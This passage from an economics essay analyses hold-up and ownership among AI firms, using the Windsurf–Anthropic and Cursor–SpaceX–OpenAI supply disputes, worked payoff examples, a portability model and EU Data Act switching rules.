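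The hold-up theory predicts this, but the developers may have feared competition from a better app. Wen and Zhu also suggest that some of the lost work would have been wasteful, since many apps already had similar features. A legal AI firm would probably find it harder to respond as the developers did, because its knowledge of law is little use in a field like accounting. It could still move from first-pass summaries to work that requires a lawyer's approval.

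Jens Foerderer and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018). They compared photography apps with similar apps in other categories before and after Google launched Google Photos in 2015, using data on 6,620 apps. Google's entry made major updates to the photography apps 9.6% more likely. Foerderer and colleagues attributed the increase to greater consumer interest in photography apps, and found little sign that developers were trying to keep up with Google. Larger and more diversified developers benefited most.

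The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Google's entry can draw new customers to one category and take existing customers from another. The benefit that Foerderer and colleagues found may be weaker when an orchestrator chooses the tools. Someone who hears about Google Photos can find a competitor in the app store, but a lawyer who asks Copilot to review a contract may never see which other tools were available. Microsoft's entry could still help rivals by persuading more law firms to buy AI products, but mainly rivals whose products law firms can buy directly.

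Business software is a closer match, since partners often deal with the platform individually and sell to companies. In *Appropriability Mechanisms and the Platform Partnership Decision* (2013), Peng Huang and colleagues studied which small software companies became certified partners of SAP, a large supplier of business software. Companies with more patents, copyrights, or trademarks, or with stronger consulting services, were more likely to join. These assets make it harder for SAP to profit by copying a partner's product.

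The result supports Hydari and Muzaffar's advice that vertical firms should keep assets a platform can't easily reproduce. Consulting relationships and a trusted name probably carry over to AI better than patents do, since a platform can often build a similar legal skill without copying protected code. But the study measured whether companies joined, not how much they invested afterwards.

Kevin Boudreau's *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010) compared two ways of opening a platform in the handheld computer industry. Letting outside companies build devices for an operating system sped up the development of new devices by up to five times. Giving up some control over the operating system itself had a much smaller effect. Similarly, a vertical AI firm may gain more from dependable access to a model than from a share in its ownership, as Rajan and Zingales's theory of access would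 suggest.

There is much less evidence on how AI platforms affect developers' investment. Xie notes that early experiments on markets for AI agents emphasise how buyers choose. Xie's paper is theoretical, and its audit of software policies is not meant as evidence about developers or markets. Kim's study of retired models measured how much code developers rewrote, but it couldn't measure how many products they decided not to build.

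Researchers could use Microsoft's launch of Copilot for Legal to fill this gap. They could compare how often the makers of legal and accounting tools updated their Copilot connectors before and after October 2026. If the makers of the legal tools cut back on Copilot connectors but kept improving the same tools for Claude and for direct customers, they were probably worried about depending on Microsoft. If they cut back everywhere, stronger competition is the more likely explanation.

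## What do the Windsurf and Cursor cases show?

Windsurf and Cursor are vertical AI firms that make tools for programmers, a field where model suppliers sell competing products. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company. In August 2026, OpenAI told Cursor that it would stop supplying models, two weeks after SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, had bought Cursor. The contracts are private, but the companies gave reasons publicly, so we can compare what they did with what the two theories predict.

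### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf let users choose among several suppliers' models and recommended Claude. By April 2025, Windsurf had $100 million in annual revenue, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic had entered the same market in February with its own tool, Claude Code.

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin could offer the new models on launch day, but Windsurf couldn't. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was also withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Anthropic had given less than five days' notice, as Blumberg reported in *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf’s Access to Claude Models* (2025).

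Windsurf described its response in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which now belongs to Cognition. Windsurf could get some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but not enough for all its users. It therefore removed direct access for people on free plans and trials, warned other users of possible shortages, and cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Anyone could still use Claude in Windsurf by entering their own API key and paying Anthropic directly. Techzine reported that users complained this was more expensive and more complicated.

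Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that reports of OpenAI's takeover of Windsurf were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to focus on lasting partnerships.

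OpenAI never bought Windsurf. In July 2025 Google hired some of Windsurf's team, and Cognition then bought the company (Asplund 2026, *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*). By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

The division of Windsurf illustrates the property-rights theory's point that skills stay with the people who have them. Google could hire the engineers without buying the product, and Cognition, which bought the product, did not get all of them.

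### What Windsurf had at risk

Hold-up requires a relationship-specific investment. Windsurf had presumably tuned its harness to Claude, and Li and colleagues' tests of Claude and GPT-6 Astra show how much such tuning can matter. But Windsurf played this down in its statement, saying that building software around a model wasn't hard and that the product's value lay in its interface, saved workflows, security features and understanding of a customer's code. All of these could work with another supplier's model.

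Windsurf had good reason to reassure its customers, but events partly support what it told them. It could immediately promote Gemini as a substitute, and anyone with an API key could still use Claude in Windsurf, so its engineering kept most of its value. Customers were probably harder to keep, because those who wanted Claude could get it more easily from Cursor. The money Windsurf had spent to win these customers was sunk, and was specific to Anthropic to the extent that they would leave without Claude.

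Anthropic doesn't seem to have tried to take this value by charging more. Windsurf said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity", and neither company mentioned a demand for a higher price. A supplier engaged in hold-up would have kept selling at a higher price, but Anthropic refused to sell and gave up whatever Windsurf would have paid.

That makes sense only if the sale would have done Anthropic more harm than the revenue was worth. It might have helped OpenAI compete with Claude Code, and it might have used chips that could have served other customers. The Decoder also suggested that data generated by Claude might end up with OpenAI, but Kaplan didn't give this as a reason.

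Because chips were scarce, Anthropic lost little revenue by refusing Windsurf, since it could sell the same capacity to someone else. The shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf, when Cursor and other competitors got Claude 4 at launch. Anthropic restored Windsurf's direct access in July, which also fits the explanation that it had been refusing a rival, though it may have had more capacity by then.

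A refusal to supply can discourage investment as much as hold-up does. Common ownership is the usual remedy for hold-up, but it would not have helped here. Windsurf lost one supplier merely because it might come under common ownership with another.

### Cursor runs short of compute

Cursor faced the same competition from its suppliers on a larger scale. Claude Code overtook it in annualised revenue in late 2025, according to Asplund, who also estimates that Cursor was spending about $120 to provide the service for every $100 customers paid, a gross margin of about −20%. More customers wouldn't necessarily help, because much of their use ran through other companies' expensive models, as IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) points out.

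Cursor set its own prices and may have accepted losses to attract users, so a negative margin doesn't show that its suppliers were holding it up.

Whatever caused the losses, Cursor responded by building part of its suppliers' asset itself. It released Composer, its first coding model for agents, in late 2025. kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026) describes how Cursor began by further training an open model, did much more of the training itself for Composer 2, and then started training models from scratch.

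Each step reduced Cursor's dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI but required more chips, which made Cursor more dependent on whoever could supply them. In April 2026 Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". kwokchain observes that competing with the best models, unlike training a cheaper model to improve margins, costs billions of dollars, if the chips are available at all.

### The option to buy Cursor

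SpaceX had the chips through its February merger with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which ran the Colossus data centres in Memphis and developed Grok. On 21 April, SpaceX and Cursor announced that they would train models together. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition*, 2026).

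Cursor had another way to raise money. It was hours from closing a $2 billion funding round, according to Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026), and SiliconANGLE put the valuation under discussion at more than $50 billion. Cursor abandoned the round after agreeing to work with SpaceX.

The $10 billion payment could protect Cursor from hold-up during the joint work. If SpaceX abandoned the purchase, Cursor would have $10 billion and a business that investors had recently been willing to value at more than $50 billion. Together these roughly equalled the purchase price, so SpaceX would gain little by threatening to abandon the purchase unless Cursor accepted a lower price.

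The protection would have weakened if the joint work had made Cursor more dependent on SpaceX. Suppose that after months of training on Colossus, Cursor were worth only $35 billion on its own. With the $10 billion payment, it would have $45 billion if SpaceX left, so SpaceX could let the option lapse and offer $50 billion. An option to buy doesn't stop its holder from making a lower offer, as in Yao and colleagues' example of a supplier and customer. The agreement may also not have been binding. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) noted that the 72-word announcement didn't mention whether it was.

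In June, just after listing on the stock market, SpaceX agreed to pay the full $60 billion in shares. This doesn't necessarily mean that the joint training had gone well. By Asplund's figures, SpaceX's value had doubled since April, from $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion, so the purchase cost its shareholders about 2.4% of the company instead of 4.8%. The purchase closed on 14 August.

### Did the two companies' assets belong together?

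kwokchain calls Musk and SpaceX the "perfect complement" to Cursor, and in the everyday sense this is right. Cursor gained access to what Cursor described as the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. SpaceX gained a popular product with what it called wide "distribution to expert software engineers", according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It also gained data on how programmers edit code and which suggestions they accept, which could help it train a better coding model.

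Hart and Moore's prediction is about assets that are useless without each other, like a lock and its key. SpaceX's chips are useful without Cursor, since Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent some of them and Google pays $920 million. Cursor's product was also useful without SpaceX's chips. By June, Cursor had annualised revenue of about $2.6 billion according to IDC, or $4 billion according to Asplund.

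Without strict complementarity, the best owner under the theory depends on whose investment matters more. SpaceX should own Cursor if the product's quality depends mostly on training a better model, and if owning Cursor gives SpaceX more reason to train one. If quality depends mostly on what Cursor's engineers learn about programmers, Cursor should own the model and perhaps rent the chips. Cursor could hardly have bought SpaceX, so the best arrangement in theory may not have been available.

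A contract can specify access to chips fairly well, because the number of chips and their running time are easy to measure. It is harder to specify which experiments run first when chips are scarce, or how far to adapt Grok to Cursor's harness. A single owner can settle these questions without new negotiations. IDC expects Cursor to train each generation of its models on its own timetable now that it has access to Colossus. This advantage of single ownership is closer to Williamson's argument about adaptation than to the property-rights theory.

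But SpaceX and Cursor made much of their joint investment before the purchase. SpaceX said in June that they had been training a model together for months (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). They released Grok 4.5 in July, a month before the deal closed. A contract was therefore enough to start the work, though both sides may have invested more because they expected to have one owner soon.

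The theory also predicts that the sellers will have less reason to invest. Nusca reported that each of Cursor's four founders held 4.5% of the company. That stake was worth $2.7 billion at the purchase price, or about 0.1% of SpaceX's $2.64 trillion valuation at the time. If a founder's idea added $1 billion to Cursor's value, the founder would have gained $45 million before the sale but only about $1 million after it. Bonuses, promotion or pride in the product may make up some of the difference. In the property-rights model, sellers invest less because their bargaining position weakens, rather than because their shareholding shrinks, but both changes reduce their share of what they create.

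### OpenAI gives notice

On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor, proposing 12 November as the shutoff date. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days. It would not supply Cursor with any future models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra.

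OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service by *distilling* its models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Within hours, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said Anthropic planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

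Truell also said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). If those models brought in the same share of revenue, they would account for $130 million to $200 million a year on the two estimates above. Cursor could keep some of that revenue by moving users to Claude, Grok or Composer.

The 5% may understate what Cursor could lose. A programmer who uses OpenAI's models for one difficult task a week adds little to the traffic but might leave Cursor if those models disappeared. The figure also covered only the models that Cursor already had. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, competing tools could offer it and Cursor couldn't. Cursor's contract gave it time to replace the old models but no right to the new one.

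The shutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthened protections on how others can use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would make Astra available to more developers and businesses.

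### Was OpenAI seeking better terms?

The outcome in the Cursor case looks more like hold-up than Anthropic's refusal to supply Windsurf. OpenAI threatened to leave, negotiated past its own deadline and got a contract it liked better. Cursor had worked with OpenAI's models for nearly four years, so it had presumably invested in making them run well in its harness.

But OpenAI had little bargaining power. It handled a small part of Cursor's traffic, Anthropic was ready to handle more, and Cursor's new owner had its own models. The stricter limits on outputs also addressed a risk that the purchase had increased. Cursor could have used OpenAI's answers to train Composer before August, but after that the answers could also help Grok, whose developer had already admitted to copying.

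The price OpenAI charges Grok Build would be better evidence, but neither company has published it. If it is now higher than the price for a similar customer that could easily leave, OpenAI probably used the threat to take some of Cursor's quasi-rent. If the price is the same and only the limits on outputs have changed, fear of copying is the better explanation.

Competition gave OpenAI another reason to withdraw from Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, because programmers who wanted OpenAI's best models would have one fewer place to use them, and that this helped explain why OpenAI was willing to give up the revenue from Cursor.

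Two facts suggest that copying mattered more than competition. First, the original plan would have let programmers keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. This would have been a weak way to push them towards Codex, but it would have given OpenAI a direct contract with each of them and, as IDC notes, made misuse easier to trace. Second, OpenAI came back once it had better protections, even though Codex and Grok Build were still competitors and a purely competitive motive would have remained.

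IDC also points out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. The distrust came from the conduct of other companies with the same owner. Cursor's four-year record would have been a good reason to trust it if it were still independent, but after the sale SpaceX could decide what happened to the outputs. In terms of property-rights theory, SpaceX had acquired the residual control rights, and OpenAI's old contract with Cursor left too many uses of the outputs unsettled.

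Scarce capacity explains less here than in Windsurf's case. OpenAI didn't mention it, and the December agreement expanded access.

### The supplier left out of the model

The example of V and P has one vertical firm and one platform, so a purchase can affect only those two. Hart and Moore's version allows any number of people, but what a group can earn depends only on its own members' skills and assets. Nobody loses when other people trade, so nobody has a reason to refuse to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI did have a reason, because what they sold could help a competitor.

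Suppose P's investment matters most, so that buying V raises P and V's net joint gain from $35 million to $37.5 million. Now add Q, a second model supplier. V's use of Q's model creates another $6 million, which V and Q split equally. If P buys V, Q expects P to copy the answers of Q's model, which would cost Q $7 million. That loss is more than the $6 million that V and Q gain by trading, so Q stops supplying V.

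V and P gain $2.5 million from the purchase but lose V's $3 million from trading with Q, so they are better off staying separate. In a model with only two parties, the purchase would look worthwhile.

A contract that limits copying can change this. If it reduces the expected cost to Q from $7 million to $2 million, V and Q can again gain by trading. They have $4 million to share after allowing for that cost, or $2 million each. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

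| Arrangement | V and P together | Q |
|---|---|---|
| V stays independent | 38 | 3 |
| P buys V and Q leaves | 37.5 | 0 |
| P buys V and Q stays, with limits on copying | 39.5 | 2 |

The last row resembles the December agreement. The purchase is now worthwhile for V and P, and Q prefers selling to leaving, although Q would have been better off if V had stayed independent. The example leaves out the cost of enforcing the limits and anything P would have gained by copying.

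V and P have no reason to count Q's loss when they decide whether to merge. If they gained $4 million from the purchase but Q left, they would lose V's $3 million income from Q and still be $1 million better off. They would go ahead, even though Q would lose $3 million and the three companies together would lose $2 million.

The purchase also changes V's position with its remaining suppliers. IDC expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic once OpenAI left, which would have let Anthropic ask for better terms. But common ownership with Grok gave Cursor a supplier that had little reason to leave. Which effect is larger depends on how many of Cursor's users would accept Grok in place of Claude.

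### Why Anthropic treated Cursor differently

Anthropic refused to supply Windsurf when OpenAI might buy it, but offered Cursor more capacity after SpaceX had bought it. SpaceX was also a rival of Anthropic, so ownership by a competitor can't fully explain these decisions.

Anthropic depended on SpaceX for chips. According to The VC Corner's *SpaceX Just Filed the Biggest IPO in History* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, about $45 billion in total, and either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. IDC considers this dependence a plausible reason for Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic had cut off Cursor, SpaceX could have threatened to take the chips back, though doing so would have lost it a very large customer. The contract may therefore have worked like an exchange of hostages.

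The same contract suggests a simpler explanation. Kaplan said in 2025 that a lack of computing capacity was part of the reason for the Windsurf decision, and by August 2026 Anthropic had rented much more capacity. It could also expect some of Cursor's users to switch from OpenAI's models to Claude. Anthropic might have made the same offer even if SpaceX had no way to retaliate.

A two-party model would also leave out the first explanation. The chip contract has no terms about coding tools, but it may have protected Cursor's access to Claude better than a clause in Cursor's own contract could have. This protection lasts only as long as the chip deal does. If Anthropic found enough chips elsewhere, it would have less to lose by leaving Grok Build.

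### What a vertical firm should expect from a sale

A vertical firm can lose a supplier before its own sale is complete. Windsurf lost direct access to Claude for its free users when Anthropic acted on reports that OpenAI would buy the firm. The sale then fell through, leaving Windsurf without a new owner to make up for the lost access. Cursor negotiated from a stronger position because SpaceX would have owed it $10 billion if the purchase hadn't gone ahead.

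The notice period also made a large difference. Windsurf had less than five days to find other capacity. Cursor had 76 days and then an extension, and the two sides used the time to reach an agreement. A change-of-control clause lets a supplier leave, but a long notice period in the clause can keep the service running while the supplier and the new owner decide whether they can trust each other.

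TechTalks' *OpenAI’s Cursor cutoff makes the ultimate business case for open-source AI* (2026) concludes that companies building AI products should own their model's weights. Cursor was less exposed than Windsurf because it relied less on any one supplier, partly thanks to Composer. But OpenAI supplied Cursor while Cursor was developing Composer, and gave notice only when Cursor joined a company with a larger model and a record of copying. Owning a model can make a firm less dependent on its suppliers but also give them a reason to stop supplying it.

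The risk for a legal AI firm depends on its buyer and its customers. OpenAI holds shares in Harvey, and this hasn't stopped Harvey from using Claude and Gemini. If OpenAI bought the whole company, Anthropic would be selling Claude to OpenAI, which is what Kaplan objected to in Windsurf's case. Losing access to rival models might still hurt Harvey less than it would hurt a coding tool, because programmers often choose a model by name, while a lawyer who wants a sound contract may not mind which model drafted it. Harvey would lose most on tasks where Claude or Gemini did clearly better than OpenAI's models, and OpenAI should subtract that loss from the price it would pay.

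## Can a vertical AI firm protect its investment without integrating?

A vertical AI firm that can't get a strong contract and doesn't want to merge can still make its investment easier to move to another platform. In the earlier example, an integration costs $7 million to build and is worth $10 million with one platform but only $2 million elsewhere. The firm would receive $6 million, so it doesn't build. If the integration were worth $5 million elsewhere, the firm would receive 5 + (10 − 5)/2 = $7.5 million, and it would build. The platform would have to pay the firm more because the firm could leave, even if it never did.

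The firm receives only half of whatever it adds to its outside option. It gains $0.5 million by building, so it won't spend more than that to make the integration portable. But the two companies together gain $3 million from the integration, so they would still benefit if portability cost $2.9 million. The platform gets $2.5 million if the firm builds and nothing otherwise, so it has reason to pay part of the cost.

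The firm has more reason to build only if the integration itself is worth more elsewhere. As before, a fixed sum from elsewhere, such as the profit on a second product, wouldn't encourage the firm to build.

The firm's protection also depends on whether it can earn money elsewhere during the talks. If it can do so only after leaving for good, de Meza and Lockwood's rule applies. The firm would then get $5 million whether its outside option was worth $2 million or $5 million, and would build only if the option was worth more than $7 million. A firm that already runs on a second platform is therefore better protected than one that only has the right to move.

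### A second model supplier

Multi-homing means building a product so that it works with several platforms at once. Harvey does this with both model suppliers and orchestrators.

Much of the cost of using several suppliers is fixed. The firm has to test and adapt its product for each supplier, and repeat some of that work whenever a supplier releases or retires a model. If this takes a team costing $1 million a year, it would use about 0.25% of Harvey's revenue but 20% of the revenue of a firm that takes in $5 million. This protection would therefore be most expensive, relative to revenue, for the firms with the least bargaining power.

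The cost of adding a second model also depends on the task. Hydari and Muzaffar note that in healthcare a firm can offer summaries as a separate component, while diagnosis and care planning need clinical governance. A medical AI firm could test a second model's summaries against records its staff have already checked. For diagnosis, clinicians might have to evaluate each model separately, so adding a second could cost nearly as much as adding the first. The firm might sensibly keep a backup for summaries and depend on one supplier for diagnosis.

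Multi-homing can also make the product worse, because a harness designed to work acceptably with every model may not get the best performance from any of them. A firm that splits its purchases may also lose a volume discount.

### Several orchestrators

Hydari and Muzaffar advise vertical firms to support several orchestrators and to keep direct relationships with customers where accountability matters. The direct relationships probably protect a firm more.

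Suppose a legal AI firm earns $6 million a year through Copilot and $4 million through Claude. If Microsoft drops the firm's tool, the $4 million helps the firm survive, but the firm would have earned it anyway. The firm's outside option against Microsoft depends on how many Copilot users would follow the firm elsewhere. If a quarter of them would open the firm's own product or switch to Claude, that option is worth $1.5 million a year. With model suppliers, by contrast, the firm chooses which model to call, so it can move all its customers at once.

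Avoiding dependence also has a cost. Suppose the firm could spend the same $7 million on a general connector worth $8 million with any orchestrator. It would keep the whole $8 million, because it could earn as much elsewhere, and make a $1 million profit. The firm is right to choose this over the specialised integration, which would have lost it $1 million. But the joint gain falls from $3 million to $1 million, and this $2 million loss is the kind that the theories of hold-up and ownership describe.

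The advice is therefore sound for a firm that can't get better protection, but less so for one that can. If the platform could credibly promise the firm $8.5 million from the specialised integration, each company would earn $1.5 million, more than it would with the general connector.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it, subject to its licence. If several hosting companies offer the same model, a firm can change host and keep using its prompts, harness and fine-tuned weights. Its work is still specific to the model, but no longer to one supplier. The model's developer also can't retire a copy that the firm holds. The firm can get this protection without owning chips or training a model, so it doesn't need to integrate.

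The better an open model is at the firm's own tasks, the more it protects the firm. Narayanan and Kapur argue that open models are good enough for a growing share of uses. Suppose an open model would make the integration worth $6 million elsewhere, after the cost of running the model. The firm would then receive 6 + (10 − 6)/2 = $8 million from its present platform and would build. If its customers needed harder legal reasoning and the open model made the integration worth only $3 million elsewhere, the firm would receive $6.5 million and still wouldn't build.

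A firm's growth can weaken this outside option, since some licences, such as Kimi K3's, set extra conditions for large sellers. The developer may also stop releasing the weights of new versions. An open model gives little protection against an orchestrator, whose power comes from its access to users.

### A right to leave

A platform can also deliberately strengthen a developer's outside option by letting the developer take its configurations, task records and permissions elsewhere. Xie (September 2026) models how this affects investment and when a platform would choose to allow it.

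The platform first commits to a level of portability, *p*, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most feasible. A rival platform then announces how much of an exported record it will recognise. Each developer then chooses its investment, *e*. The first platform sets its fee, or changes routing to the same effect, only after seeing these investments. Finally, developers stay or leave.

Because the platform sets the fee last, it can leave each developer with only what the developer could earn by going elsewhere. Xie writes this protected return as *r*(*p*) for each unit of investment. The investment costs *ce*²/2, where *c* determines how quickly costs rise, so the developer's profit is

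*r*(*p*)*e* − *ce*²/2.

The next unit of investment costs *ce* and brings in *r*(*p*). The developer invests until the two are equal, which gives

*e* = *r*(*p*)/*c*.

First-best investment is higher because it also accounts for the part of the developer's direct value that the platform can take and the value that the developer's work adds to other agents, as when a payment agent lets them complete a purchase. If *F*′ is the direct value of another unit of investment and *G*′ is its value through other agents, the first best requires *F*′ + *G*′ = *ce*. Developers invest too little whenever *F*′ + *G*′ exceeds *r*(*p*). Even if portability protected all of a developer's direct value, the developer would still ignore *G*′.

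Xie's numerical example has six developers, with *c* = 4 and *r* = 0.8 + 2*p*. Without portability (*p* = 0), each developer's investment *e* is 0.8/4 = 0.20. At that level, additional investment would create about 5.0 in value per unit, of which the developer would keep 0.8. The platform earns the most when *p* is 0.42, which raises investment to 0.41, still below the first-best level of about 0.65.

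The table shows the consequences, calculated from Xie's formulas and parameters. The last column also includes business that moves to rivals, which Xie treats in the example as a transfer and not a loss.

| Portability | Investment per developer | Platform's profit | Profit per developer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.83 | 0.08 | 7.31 |
| 0.42 (best for the platform) | 0.41 | 8.82 | 0.34 | 10.91 |
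| 0.84 (best overall) | 0.62 | 7.07 | 0.77 | 11.97 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 5.55 | 0.98 | 11.83 |

Xie chose these parameters for illustration and did not calibrate them to any market. They show that a platform can profit from letting developers leave, but not how often real platforms would.

### When portability pays for the platform

Portability brings the platform more investment, but the platform must leave developers a larger return on everything they build, including what they would have built anyway. It also pays to export the records, loses some business to rivals, and bears part of the harm when a record is false or out of date. A small amount of portability is profitable if the extra investment is worth more than all these costs. In the example, the first small increase in portability brings extra investment worth about five times the extra return left to developers.

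How much portability the platform allows depends heavily on the benefit to other agents. If that benefit were zero and the other parameters stayed the same, the platform would allow none. It would begin to allow some once the benefit reached about a fifth of the direct value. A payment or identity agent would probably meet this condition, but a contract-review tool might not if its output goes to a lawyer and no other agent uses it.

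Even a platform that gains from portability usually allows too little of it, because it counts developers' higher profits as a cost. It can also allow too much, if moving between platforms burdens others with duplicated systems or security risks.

Xie's assumption that the platform takes everything except the developer's outside return is harsh. If the platform and developer split the gains equally, investment without portability would be about 0.49 instead of 0.20, provided each developer could bargain over everything it adds to other agents' work. If the six developers pooled that benefit and shared it equally, each would invest about 0.31. Portability still increases investment under either assumption.

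A more serious difficulty is that this protection depends on the platform keeping its promise of portability, even though it can't commit to a fee. Xie argues that the two differ because fees and routing must respond to computing costs and safety problems, whereas anyone can check whether the platform has exported a fixed list of records. This argument is persuasive for files, but a developer's reputation is useful only if the next platform trusts it. If the rival recognised half of the record at *p* = 0.42, the protected return would be 0.8 + 2 × 0.42 × 0.5 = 1.22, and investment would fall from 0.41 to about 0.31. Each platform may also wait for the other to act first, because exporting records is pointless if nobody accepts them. Xie suggests that platforms could agree to recognise each other's records.

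### Portability or a fixed fee?

A platform could instead promise to leave developers a larger share. If *x* is the extra return this promise protects, then *e* = (0.8 + *x* + 2*p*)/4, assuming the rival recognises the whole record. A promise of *x* = 0.84 therefore produces the same investment as *p* = 0.42.

The platform should compare the costs of portability and a fee promise. In the example, portability of 0.42 costs about 0.14 in lost business and harm from bad records. A fee promise reduces the platform's flexibility when circumstances change. Suppose this loss costs 0.2*x*², an invented figure. Relying on the promise alone would then also cost about 0.14. Combining a promise of *x* = 0.41 with portability of *p* = 0.21 would protect the same investment for about 0.07, because the cost of each rises faster the more the platform relies on it.

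Xie recommends a short fee guarantee for investments with a known payback period, and portable evidence for long-lived investments whose future use is hard to specify. A legal AI firm that expects a connector to pay for itself in a year could ask for stable fees for that year. If the firm has built up a record of thousands of successful contract reviews, the right to take that record to another platform would be more useful.

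### Does competition between model suppliers make hold-up minor?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that models are largely interchangeable, which gives a reason to think a vertical AI firm can protect its investment without integrating. They draw on the *Bertrand paradox*, in which companies selling identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. They argue that model supply comes unusually close to this case because benchmarks let customers see how similar the leading models are, suppliers have similar costs and can serve the whole market, and competition from cheaper models makes collusion unlikely.

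If this is right, a supplier can exploit only the cost of switching, which is often modest, so hold-up through model prices should usually be minor.

But competition doesn't remove switching costs. Narayanan and Kapur note that the Bertrand model omits these costs and covers only one round of competition. They also name cloud computing as one of the few infrastructure businesses that have escaped thin margins. Cloud companies did this partly through spending commitments, fees for moving data out, and services that customers found hard to replace.

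Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to do something similar by selling more than model access. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, works like a digital colleague. If such an agent joins every team in a company, it accumulates knowledge that nobody has written down. They warn that without portability, it could become an employee the company can't fire. Users may also lose the skills to work without a particular product, or keep using one they trust because they can't easily judge the quality of its advice.

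Strong lock-in is still mostly a forecast, and some efforts to create it have failed so far. Narayanan and Kapur describe OpenAI's GPT store as unsuccessful and Claude's plugins as too thin to make switching difficult. They also expect large customers to demand portability before signing.

For vertical firms, the two arguments apply to different platforms. Competition between model suppliers limits what a supplier can charge, especially if the firm has tested an alternative. It does much less to limit an orchestrator whose customers are locked in, because those customers tie the vertical firm to the orchestrator too.

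Competition also protects a firm less when its suppliers sell rival products. Narayanan and Kapur cite a stronger prediction than their own, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that leading AI companies will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products. If he is right, several suppliers could offer vertical firms worse access at the same time, and having accounts with all of them would not help much. An open-weight model would then be the more useful alternative.

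### What EU rules on switching require

The European Union's Data Act gives customers of "data processing services", which include cloud computing, a legal right to leave. The contract can require at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend this period once, for as long as it considers appropriate. Meanwhile, the provider must keep the service running and give reasonable help. After the switch, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

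Providers may currently charge customers for switching, but only at cost, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. They can still charge ordinary service fees and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a large spending commitment could still deter a customer from leaving. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, adds that a customer may also have to pay two providers during the move, and pay engineers to test and reconnect its software. When a customer uses two services in parallel, a provider may pass on the actual cost of transferring data, so multi-homing can remain more expensive than a single move.

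The EU Data Act's definition of a data processing service covers on-demand access to shared computing resources that are "configurable, scalable and elastic", but doesn't mention AI models. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model API sold to businesses by the token is hard to exclude, because the customer is in substance buying computing. The case for including models hosted by cloud companies, such as those on Amazon Bedrock, is even stronger. Consumer chat products probably fall outside the definition, since their users pay for answers, much as subscribers to a streaming service pay for music.

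Gauci's reading is plausible, but the courts have not settled the question, and the European Commission's guidance isn't binding. EU governments and the European Parliament are also negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a broader revision of digital law. Gauci expects the proposal to give providers stronger grounds for withholding trade secrets.

A vertical AI firm may also owe these rights to its own customers. Gauci thinks a legal assistant that only supplies research or drafts is probably outside the rules, but one that lets customers configure document retrieval and choose their own model may be covered. Law firms could then leave that assistant more easily too.

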